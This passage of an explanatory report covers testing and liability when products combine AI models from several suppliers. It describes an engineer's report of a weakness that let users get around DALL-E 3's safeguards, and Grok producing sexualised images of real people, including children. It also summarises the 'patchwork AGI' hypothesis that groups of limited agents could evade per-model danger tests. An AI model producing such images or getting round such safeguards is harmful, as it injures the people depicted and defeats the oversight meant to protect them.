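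The assembly was meant to add speech and action ranking, which are harder to judge from the published results. Li reports that speech began 0.39 seconds after one request, but doesn't measure how accurately the system recognises speech or how natural it sounds. The action scorers were right 73.6% of the time in their own validation and 63.2% in a public test of the assembled system. The two tests used different examples, so the assembly may not have caused the drop.

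Changing one part at a time can also miss gains that require changing two parts together. In the table puzzle, replacing either copy of GPT-4o mini alone appeared not to raise the score, but replacing both raised it to 100%. An integrator that suspects that two parts are limiting each other has to test all four combinations of old and new.

### Covering 1,500 systems with 60 tests

Software testers often assume that most faults involve one component or a pair of components that don't work together. On that assumption, the integrator needs to test a set of systems in which every possible pair appears at least once. The 10 language models and 6 image generators alone make 60 pairs, so the set needs at least 60 systems. Sixty systems, or 4% of the 1,500, are enough, because the integrator can rotate the recognisers and synthesisers through them so that all the other pairs appear too.

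After an update to one language model, the integrator can test 6 systems instead of 150, because 6 are enough to pair the new model with every recogniser, image generator and synthesiser. These tests will miss a fault that occurs only when three particular components are combined. To cover every set of three, the integrator would need to test at least 10 × 6 × 5 = 300 systems.

Testing a random sample only helps estimate how many of the systems are faulty. If 60 randomly chosen systems all pass, the integrator can be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of the 1,500 would fail the same test. Up to 75 systems could still fail, and the integrator wouldn't know which ones.

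The integrator could also predict the scores of untested systems from those of tested ones, if swapping in a given component always raised or lowered the score by the same amount. In the storybook tests, switching to the better image generator always raised the score, but the largest gain was more than twice the smallest. Such predictions would probably be right about the direction of a change more often than about its size.

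Interface contracts also reduce the number of tests. A contract specifies what a component will receive and what it must deliver. For booking codes, it might require the recogniser to transcribe at least 99% of codes correctly from ordinary phone audio, the language model to repeat at least 99% of them unchanged, and the synthesiser to pronounce at least 99% correctly. The agent then reads back the right code at least 97% of the time, whichever suppliers the integrator picks, because the three failure rates add up to at most 3%. This holds even if the errors are not independent. An updated language model has to pass one test against the contract instead of 150 tests in different systems.

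The guarantee holds only if the test inputs resemble what the component receives in the product, and it covers only what the contract mentions. Even if a contract had fixed the number and length of the vectors from Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the change of encoder in version 2 could still have lost the artists' styles. Software can check a format, but not whether the content is right. Li makes the same distinction for the exoskeleton assistant, which checks the form of the model's tool calls but leaves the application to decide whether to carry them out.

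### Could general ability arise from many limited systems?

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the argument about wholes and parts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do about as wide a range of mental work as a person. Most safety research assumes that AGI would arrive as one model, but under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis it could first appear in a group of more limited agents that have different skills and tools and pass work to one another. A lab could then test every model it makes, find each one below its danger threshold, and miss what the group can do. The researchers propose running such agents in controlled markets that record their dealings and track each agent's reputation.

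The table puzzle is a small example of the effect, since neither Claude nor Gemini could reliably solve it alone, but together they never failed. However, the puzzle divides into two steps, which Chen and colleagues had defined in advance. For most work, someone has to decide how to divide the job and then combine the results. If one agent does this well across many fields, much of the group's generality comes from that agent, and testing it with good tools would reveal much of the danger.

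Passing work between stages can also hurt performance. In the arithmetic experiment described at the start, four stages that exchanged only messages solved far fewer problems than a single call to the same model. Dai and colleagues' results suggest another difficulty, since decisions could be invalid even when every relevant fact was available.

A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that real agents can ask each other questions, check results and try again, which those four stages could not. A fair test would compare a group with its best member working alone on a wide range of tasks, at equal cost. The closest evidence is the comparison by Chen and colleagues, in which mixed and single-model systems made the same number of calls. The mixtures led by 5 to 9 points on existing benchmarks, which is a useful improvement but far from a new level of general ability.

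## Image tools at Microsoft and X that ran on another company's model

People sometimes find faults in a finished product that testing missed, and if the faulty model belongs to another company, they may not know whom to tell. Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, spent three months trying to report problems with Microsoft's image tools, which used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. In August 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok an image generator from Black Forest Labs with few of the usual limits, and neither company explained who had decided on those limits. xAI later built its own generator, so the Grok case also includes a period without an outside supplier.

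### The reports about Microsoft Designer

On 1 December 2023, Jones told his managers that he had found a weakness in DALL-E 3 that let users get around the safeguards against harmful output and make violent and explicit pictures. They told him to also report it to Microsoft's internal security incident desk. The desk replied the same day that it monitored threats to Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts, that the problem he reported didn't seem to affect either, and that he could send feedback through OpenAI's website. It then closed the case. Jones later gave the reply to the news site GeekWire.

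The desk was right by its own terms, since making DALL-E 3 draw a violent picture doesn't involve breaking into anything. But in its reply it didn't name anyone at Microsoft who would check whether the weakness affected Microsoft Designer, which used DALL-E 3.

Jones sent the details to OpenAI through its website on 9 December and says he got no answer. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. According to Jones, his manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain why later. He deleted it, and says he asked repeatedly over the next month for the explanation but never received one.

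In late January 2024, fake explicit pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members commonly used Microsoft Designer, among other tools. Microsoft said it was unclear where the pictures came from, but that it had strengthened its safety systems as a precaution. On 30 January Jones wrote to Washington state's attorney general and three members of Congress, calling the Swift pictures an example of the abuse he had worried about. GeekWire's account does not connect the pictures to the weakness he had reported.

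Microsoft and OpenAI both rejected Jones's main claim. Microsoft said it had investigated and confirmed that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image tools. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received the report and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said it had recommended its internal reporting channels to Jones, who replied that he had used them on the first day. Microsoft later added that it had encouraged him to go to OpenAI because the report concerned an OpenAI product, and that a senior product leader had passed on his feedback.

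Some of these accounts are compatible. OpenAI could have investigated without replying to Jones. The technique could also have made DALL-E 3 draw something harmful that a later filter caught, in which case the products' safeguards worked even though the model had a weakness. But Jones said users could make such pictures, and the companies said they couldn't. Neither company's statement included its test results, so an outsider can't tell who was right.

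Jones wrote again on 6 March 2024, this time to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. O'Brien (2024) reports in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that Jones now said Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool that also relied on DALL-E 3, sometimes added harmful content that nobody had requested. Given only the words "car accident", it tended to put a sexually objectified woman in some of the pictures. This happened without any special technique, so the companies' January finding about such a technique doesn't address the new complaint.

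Jones asked Microsoft to take the tool off the market until it was safer. Microsoft thanked him for his testing and again pointed to its internal channels. The FTC confirmed that it had the letter and declined to comment further.

### Safeguards in the model and in the product

In its January reply to Jones, OpenAI distinguished the safeguards in DALL-E 3 from those in its own products, ChatGPT and the DALL-E API. This distinction matters to integrators because a company that takes only the model may not get the product safeguards.

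| Safeguard | Where OpenAI placed it | Integrator that calls OpenAI's API | Integrator that runs its own copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the most explicit pictures from the training data | Model | Gets it | Gets it |
| Classifiers that steer the model away from harmful pictures | Model | Gets it | Gets it only if it runs the classifiers too |
| Declining requests for public figures by name | Products | Gets it | Has to build its own |
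| Refusing messages that break OpenAI's policies | Products | Gets it | Has to build its own |
| Filtering every picture before the user sees it | Products | Gets it | Has to build its own |

The last two columns are inferences from where each safeguard would normally run. The choice of training data affects the weights, so every copy of the model keeps its effects. A classifier is usually a separate model, so whoever runs the generator must also run the classifier. The other safeguards act on the request before it reaches the generator or on the picture afterwards.

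Neither company explained exactly what Microsoft had received. Microsoft referred to "our safety filters", which suggests that it ran its own. Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" lay in DALL-E 3, but that people who made pictures through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful results because the two companies put different safeguards around the model. If he was right, Microsoft's safeguards lacked some of the protections in OpenAI's. This is the judgment of one engineer who had tested the tools, and running the same prompts through both companies' tools would provide stronger evidence.

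A small difference in the filters around a model can greatly change how many harmful images reach users. Suppose a model's own safeguards stop 90% of harmful requests, and the supplier's product filters stop 95% of the rest. Then 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, get through. If an integrator uses the same model with filters that stop 80% of the rest, 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, get through, which is four times the supplier's rate.

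The safeguard most relevant to fake pictures of a celebrity is declining requests that name a public figure, and OpenAI placed this one in its products too. This makes some sense, because a newspaper's archive tool might have good reasons to draw a politician and couldn't do so with a model that had never learned any famous faces. But each integrator then has to decide on such a rule and make it work.

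The "car accident" pictures are harder for an integrator to prevent. A filter on requests can't help, because the request is harmless, and blocking the phrase would annoy people with legitimate uses for it. The remaining options are to check the finished pictures, rewrite the prompt, or wait for the supplier to retrain the model. ChatGPT writes a longer prompt for DALL-E 3 from the user's words, so the generator has fewer details to fill in from patterns learned in training. This may partly explain why Jones saw fewer problems in ChatGPT. If so, the rewriting was also acting as a safeguard, and an integrator could omit it without realising, since most people would regard it as a way to get better pictures.

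### Grok with FLUX.1

xAI released Grok-2 to paying users of X in August 2024, with image generation for the first time. The pictures came from FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs had launched at the start of that month. Within hours, users were posting pictures that rival chatbots would probably have refused to make. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot*, tried several requests herself, and Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* collected the results of others.

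| Request | Result | Who tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift nude | A clothed Swift, every time | Goldman |
| Swift and two politicians in lingerie | Drawn | The Guardian |
| Kamala Harris in handcuffs | Not drawn | Goldman |
| Barack Obama in a coffin | Drawn | Goldman |
| Robbing a bank, kidnapping someone | Not drawn | Business Insider |
| Musk carrying out mass shootings | Drawn | An intelligence analyst |

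Grok had some limits, but they followed no obvious principle, since it allowed images of a politician in a coffin but not of one in handcuffs.

The companies said very little about who had set the guardrails. heise online's *xAI releases Grok-2 with controversial image generation* quotes xAI's announcement, which mentions only a collaboration with Black Forest Labs and an experiment with its model. X had not commented on the criticism by then, and Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world". Journalists came to different conclusions. Axios wrote that Black Forest Labs "appears" to have built FLUX.1 with few of its competitors' guardrails, while Goldman saw a deliberate lack of guardrails in Grok-2. heise online attributed the choice to Musk. None of the three quotes Black Forest Labs on the subject.

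The test results offer some evidence that xAI controlled at least part of this. When Goldman asked for a nude picture, Grok returned one that it described as "Taylor Swift in a professional setting". Goldman hadn't written that description, and FLUX.1 generates only pictures, so Grok's language model most likely wrote a milder prompt and sent it to FLUX.1. The analyst in the Axios report also found that Grok would make violent pictures if the user gave a professional-sounding reason. A made-up reason can change how a language model responds, but an image generator doesn't evaluate reasons. Both results suggest that there were limits in the part of the system that xAI had built.

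They don't show how much FLUX.1 would have refused by itself. Black Forest Labs also released downloadable versions, as heise online notes, and people can run those without Grok softening their prompts. The storybook tests described earlier also used FLUX.1, but they scored quality and continuity, and nobody tried to misuse the model. A better test would send the same prompts to Grok and to a standalone copy of the same version of FLUX.1. Any picture that the standalone copy produced and Grok withheld would reveal a limit set by xAI. None of the three news reports made this comparison, so the evidence doesn't support a claim about Black Forest Labs' share of the responsibility much stronger than Axios's "appears".

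Goldman points out that other freely available tools could make all of the pictures she got from Grok. But critics were worried about the generator's combination with X, where a false picture could reach a huge audience three months before an American presidential election. xAI and X were responsible for that combination, regardless of who had made the generator.

### Grok with a model of its own

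xAI introduced its own image model, Aurora, in December 2024, and it bought X the following March. One group of companies then trained the generator, ran the chatbot and owned the network on which the pictures appeared. Nobody could refer a complaint to an outside supplier any longer.

By late December 2025, large numbers of X users were asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok's account posted the results as public replies. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, though "at least" is misleadingly precise for an estimate. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* also describes a study by the non-profit AI Forensics that drew on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok.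 Among 20,000 pictures from the week after Christmas, 30 showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

Thirty in 20,000 is 0.15%, so a test of a few hundred pictures could easily find none and look like a success. At the same rate, a million pictures would include 1,500 of this kind. The sample came from posts on X and didn't include pictures that users made privately in the Grok app, so it can't be used to estimate the total.

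xAI had not prevented this even though it had everything in-house. Reports that Grok would undress women in photographs had been appearing since May 2025. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of that year, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by year's end. X had also published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as European law requires, but none assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

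Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in its assessment because Grok was either part of X or a closely related system. An integrator can make the same kind of omission when it assesses its own software and leaves a supplier's model for the supplier to assess. X made this omission even though the platform and the model's developer had the same owner.

xAI and X acted quickly once the scandal broke. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January. By 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate pictures of people, which Ofcom (2026) welcomed while continuing its investigation. The measures did not fully work. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that the news agency Reuters found Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when users said the people had not consented.

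Several regulators opened cases, and most have yet to decide them.

| Regulator | Opened | Investigating | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January 2026 | X | Open, with no provisional decision as of October |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 15 January 2026 | X and xAI | Found in June that both broke privacy law |
| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | X | Undecided in early December |
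| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February 2026 | X and xAI | Still investigating in October |

The Canadian decision is the clearest so far. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) found that the companies had launched the image tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about privacy. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI agreed to some of the commissioner's recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers the narrower question of whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including before it deployed them.

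According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), in October the regulator set aside the part of its case about X's duties on content harmful to children, because X had fixed a gap in its age checks. Ofcom is now concentrating on illegal content.

Common ownership didn't bring X and the separate Grok app under the same rules. Ofcom could investigate X because people shared Grok's pictures there, but it concluded that British online safety law didn't cover the creation of illegal pictures in the app, where a user deals only with the chatbot. The developer, now called SpaceXAI, still agreed to restrict the app. Ofcom reports that in January the company blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and that it later blocked pornographic pictures for users in Britain. A company that runs its own model can make such changes without asking a supplier, and it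 may do so under pressure from a regulator that can't order them.

### Where to report a fault, who can fix it and who gets the blame

Jones's first report failed partly because Microsoft focused on whose model it was. Microsoft could have checked without OpenAI whether customers could make harmful pictures with its product, which was the more urgent question. It also had its own controls, and it strengthened its safety systems within days of the Swift pictures becoming news. Nobody outside the company knows whether that change addressed anything Jones had reported.

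An integrator is in a better position than a user or an employee to report a fault to the model's developer, because it usually holds most of the evidence about the failure. In a better process, Microsoft would accept the report, test its own product, forward the evidence to a named person at OpenAI and tell Jones the outcome. Microsoft says a senior product leader passed on Jones's feedback, but Jones says he learned nothing from it. Jones proposed going further, with a government system for reporting and tracking AI risks. It would protect employees from retaliation, and neither company could end the matter by closing its own case.

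The Grok case is a reason not to put too much weight on the boundary between companies. Public reports of the undressing pictures began about seven months before the scandal, and xAI needed no supplier's cooperation to respond to them. Google also controlled both its model and its product, and it suspended Gemini's pictures of people after the chatbot drew historical figures inaccurately in early 2024. Control made a quick response possible at both companies but didn't determine when either would act.

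Two rough comparisons suggest that the company running an image tool has a large influence on what users can make with it. DALL-E 3 was in both ChatGPT and Microsoft's tools, but Jones found that harmful pictures were more of a problem in Microsoft's. Grok had few limits with FLUX.1, and still had too few when it used xAI's own model. Suppliers also bear some responsibility, since Jones traced the underlying fault to DALL-E 3, and a generator that produces sexualised pictures from harmless prompts makes extra work for every company that uses it.

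The second comparison is especially rough because much more than the generator changed. In 2024 people mostly used FLUX.1 to create images from written descriptions, while the images in the scandal were altered photographs of real people, which Grok posted publicly. Editing and public replies may account for more of the harm than the change of generator. If X had offered the same features with FLUX.1, the outcome might have been just as bad.

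Public criticism mostly fell on the company whose name was on the product. Black Forest Labs made the model that generated the 2024 images, but Alejandra Caraballo, a Harvard law instructor, called Grok "one of the most reckless and irresponsible AI implementations" she had seen, and Axios put Musk's name in its headline. The criticism of Microsoft followed the same pattern once Jones turned from OpenAI's board to Microsoft's. This gives integrators a reason to care about a supplier's safeguards, but gives a little-known supplier less reason to, because most users will never hear of it. OpenAI lacked this protection because it is at least as famous for AI as Microsoft.

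These two cases became public because something went badly wrong or someone was willing to write to Congress. They don't include faults that an integrator and a supplier fixed quietly within a week, so they can't show whether products that combine different companies' models are more dangerous than products from a single company, or how often reports get lost between companies. Finding out would require figures from many companies on how many reports they received, how long they took to reply and how many faults they fixed, counted separately for their own models and those they bought in.

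## Whether a technology supplier can be liable for a chatbot

Criticism of Grok and of Microsoft's image tools fell mostly on the companies whose names were on them. A lawsuit can also target a supplier, because American law sometimes holds a component's maker liable for harm caused by the finished product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether this principle could apply to a company whose technology was allegedly used in another company's chatbot.

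Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. For ten months he had used Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI versions of fictional characters and celebrities. In October 2024 Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots and that the app lacked proper safeguards for children. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an account by Tech Justice Law, one of the two groups representing her, describes the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company.

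### Google's alleged part in the app

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. According to the complaint, they wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. The two engineers left that November to found Character Technologies, and its app opened to the public about a year later.

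In May 2023 the startup began using Google Cloud, which supplied the processors that ran its model. In August 2024 it announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to the model, and Google rehired both founders. The licence came after Sewell's death and gave technology to Google, not to the startup, so the claim that Google supplied a part depends on what Google contributed earlier.

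### Two ways a component maker can be liable

The American rule comes from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts in Florida and elsewhere rely on it, although it isn't a statute.

A component maker is liable if its part was defective and the defect caused the harm. For example, a company that sells cracked brake discs is liable for a crash they cause, even if another company built the car.

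A company can also be liable for a part that isn't itself defective if the company substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Suppose brakes designed for a small car can't stop a loaded van. A brake maker that only sold them to the van's manufacturer isn't liable under this part of the rule, but one whose engineers helped integrate them into the van's design may be.

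### The ruling of 21 May 2025

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case before anyone had tested the evidence. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let most of the others go ahead.

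Product liability requires a product, and courts generally don't count words or ideas as products. Conway separated the app's design from what its characters said. Garcia had complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about design defects like these.

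Conway then considered whether Google had supplied a part. Google would not have done so if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She cited a case in which the makers of a brand-name drug had not "supplied" the label that a generic manufacturer chose to copy. But Garcia also alleged that Google had first built the underlying model and contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development.

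Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. Conway found this sufficient for substantial participation and contrasted it with an earlier case in which Johnson Controls had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case held that joint design alone wasn't substantial participation, because most components are meant to work inside something larger.

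The comparison shows a weakness in the ruling, because the seat designers at least worked on how their part would fit the car, while a company can supply all the computing power for an app without influencing how the app treats a child. Garcia would probably have needed evidence that Google helped decide how the model would behave in the app.

Conway pointed to the model's humanlike manner as the defect, the last element of the component claim. That manner allegedly led Sewell to read too much into the model's words.

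Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the startup's wrongdoing. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, and routine business services don't count as substantial help. Conway found that Google had tailored its services to the startup's needs, and that its internal reports on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that it knew of the wrongdoing. One precedent she cited involved a bank whose investigators had looked into a fraudster's own accounts. Google's researchers had studied Google's model rather than the startup's later app, so the inference that they knew about the app's defects is weaker.

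Google disagreed with the ruling. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it". Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, called the decision historic but said that the court "did not pick winners or losers". The ruling does not establish that Google supplied a part, that the app was defective or that the app caused Sewell's death.

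### Eric Goldman's criticism

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that the court's reasoning could make any company that lets others build on its language model strictly liable for whatever they build. Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Goldman expects that suppliers would respond by offering only their own products, which would concentrate the industry further. He says he isn't enough of an expert in product liability to know how novel the ruling is.

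This reading is broader than the ruling. Conway relied on allegations that Google did much more than sell access to a model, and she accepted the car-seat decision, which protects ordinary suppliers. The worry is more justified where the model itself is defective, because the supplier's lack of involvement in the product is then no defence. If a court held that sounding human is a defect in a language model, and not just in an app that offers companionship to children, the supplier of the model behind almost any chatbot could face liability.

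Goldman also expected the evidence to change the assessment of Google's liability. Google might have fixed the problems its employees raised in 2021, or believed that Character Technologies had, and its cloud services might be less tailored than Garcia alleged. He also rejects the distinction between an app's design and its expression, because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app communicates.

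### A settlement, then a bankruptcy

No court examined that evidence. A court filing on 7 January 2026 disclosed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, including Google. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the defendants had also settled four other families' cases and that the terms were not available. Conway dismissed the case that month and gave the parties time to finalise the deal, according to Levine (2026), in *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The companies admitted no wrongdoing. The May 2025 ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of unproven allegations. Other courts may find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it.

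Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Citing Reuters, the German site F-NEWS reports in *Character.AI ist insolvent* that the five settlements were still neither final nor paid. Without the settlement terms, outsiders can't tell how much of the money was to come from Google.

The lawsuits were only one cause of the collapse. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the chief executive's court declaration, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August. It was losing $8–9 million a month even after it stopped developing its own models and began adapting models with downloadable weights.

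Two planned sales would together bring in less than those eight months of computing cost. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, would buy the app, and that Disney would pay another $20 million for a technology licence. The court has scheduled a hearing on both for 7 December.

In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. A buyer would then own the app without owing anything to people the app had already harmed. Those people would have to claim against the money from the sale, usually after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy had been paid. Insurance may cover some of what they are owed.

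### When the integrator can't pay

Bankruptcy can pause lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but it doesn't automatically end claims against others, such as a supplier. How much the supplier must then pay depends on state law. Suppose a court awards a family $5 million and finds the integrator 70% responsible and a supplier 30%, but the integrator is bankrupt and pays 20 cents for every dollar it owes.

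| Who is liable, and under what rule | From the integrator | From the supplier | Family receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the integrator, for the whole award | $1.0 million | Nothing | $1.0 million |
| Both, each for its own share | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | $2.2 million |
| Both, each for the whole award if necessary | $1.0 million | $4.0 million | $5.0 million |

Florida generally limits each defendant's liability to its own share of the damages. Even there, this family receives more than twice as much if it can also recover from a solvent supplier. In a state that lets the family collect the full damages from either company, the supplier also pays whatever the bankrupt integrator can't.

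Suppliers often ask integrators for an indemnity, a promise to cover the supplier's legal costs and damages. That promise loses most of its value if the integrator goes bankrupt, so a supplier that works closely with a startup has reason to check the startup's finances and insurance.

### A tutor made from four suppliers' models

Suppose a small company sells a chemistry tutor that talks with schoolchildren and draws diagrams. Spoken answers have to be short, so engineers from the language model's supplier help tune the model for the product. The tuned model gives shorter answers but often omits safety warnings that the original would have included. A pupil asks about an experiment, follows the tutor's answer at home and is burned.

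| Component | What its supplier did | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Sold ordinary API access | Low, if it transcribed the question correctly |
| Language model | Helped tune the product | Highest of the four |
| Speech synthesiser | Built a voice to the company's specification | Low, since making a part to order isn't normally enough |
| Image generator | Published weights that the company downloaded | Low, if its diagram was accurate |

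The original language model wasn't defective, because it gave the warnings. The case against its supplier would be that its engineers took a substantial part in the tuning, that the tuning made the tutor unsafe for children, and that the missing warning led to the burn. The supplier could reply that the company had demanded short answers and approved the result.

The pupil's lawyers would also have to present the claim carefully. Under Conway's distinction, the instructions the tutor spoke look like expression, while tuning a children's product in a way that removes warnings looks like a design choice. Another question is whether a model available only through an API is a product at all, which Conway didn't address separately. The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids much of this difficulty by explicitly covering software.

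The recogniser's supplier could be liable instead if the recogniser had turned "without heating it" into "with heating it", even if the supplier had not helped design the chatbot. But the pupil would have to prove that the recogniser was defective, and a single mistake would not be enough because every recogniser makes some. The pupil would also need the integrator's records to prove which component had failed.

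The liability of the image generator's developer is the least certain. Conway's remark about public technology concerned a company that built something similar for itself. Downloaded weights are the component itself, so her ruling doesn't settle whether publishing them makes a developer a component supplier.

### Whether the rule discourages help with safety

The tutor example suggests an unwelcome lesson for suppliers, which is to sell access and stay out of customers' products. Imagine a product with a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year, and a supplier that keeps its distance and would be liable for 5% of such harms. Its yearly risk of liability is

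0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%.

If its engineers help make the product safer, the chance of harm falls to 0.4%, but a court is now 50% likely to hold the supplier liable if harm occurs:

0.004 × 0.50 = 0.2%.

The product causes 60% less harm, but the supplier's risk quadruples. Helping would lower the supplier's risk only if it cut the chance of harm below 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and a supplier also gains sales and reputation by helping. The example shows only that a supplier can have an incentive not to help even when its help would reduce harm.

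The rule gives suppliers some protection. A supplier that helps with safety can be liable only if the integration makes the product defective and the defect causes harm, so failing to remove an existing danger shouldn't count. The Restatement's official comments also say that technical advice about a component isn't, by itself, substantial participation. For language models, the line between advice and joint design is unclear, since an engineer who suggests a safer prompt may be writing part of the product.

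The aiding-and-abetting claim could discourage safety research in a similar way, because Garcia used Google's own research as evidence of what Google knew. But avoiding research doesn't protect a supplier from strict liability for a defective model, since that liability doesn't depend on knowledge. Research also gives a supplier the chance to fix a problem before it harms anyone, and a record of the fix would help its defence.

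A supplier faces less risk of liability for help it offers to every customer than for help it gives to one. Published safety guidance, standard filters and test results look like the routine services that Conway distinguished from Google's tailored ones. A small company building its first product for children may need more, such as an engineer to review its prompts and test conversations. Under the present rule, a cautious supplier has the most reason to refuse that kind of help.

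## What European and American law asks of suppliers and integrators

The settlement with Megan Garcia left no final ruling on what a supplier owes the users of an integrator's product. The European Union has tried to answer such questions in advance, through the AI Act and a new directive on defective products. American states have mostly written rules for the few companies that train the largest models.

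The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several of those dates in July 2026.

| European rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers, including Article 53 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models marketed before then |
| Marking of AI-generated content, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems marketed before August |
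| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as grading exams, including Article 25 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules are the strictest. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the areas they cover. A high-risk system put on the market before the rules start to apply to it stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

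### Who counts as a provider

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act treats models and systems separately. A supplier that offers a language model to European integrators is the provider of the model, and an integrator that builds the model into an app and sells the app is normally the provider of the system. A school or business that uses the app in its work is a deployer and has lighter duties.

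An integrator can also become the provider of a model it had no part in making. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a supplier sells a model only outside the EU and has clearly ruled out its use inside the EU, an integrator that puts the model into a product for the European market takes on the supplier's duties. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

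Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. This must include at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size and architecture, input and output formats, integration instructions, and training data sources. The provider must also give detailed documentation of tests and their results to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request. Integrators have no clear right to this documentation, although it would help them choose components.

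The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech or read text aloud doesn't count as general-purpose, however much computation its training used. In the airline cascade of Nova-3, GPT-5.4 and Sonic 3, probably only OpenAI has Article 53 duties, so the integrator depends on its contracts for information about the speech recogniser, the component most likely to get a booking code wrong.

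Under the EU AI Act, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to document it for integrators, unless it is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A licence that restricts use, for example to research, doesn't qualify for the exemption.

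*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that an integrator has to meet its own duties even if its supplier has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, and that authorities can penalise both companies at once for different violations.

### A third of the original computing

Integrators often retrain a supplier's model for their own purpose. The Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is

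C_change > C_original / 3,

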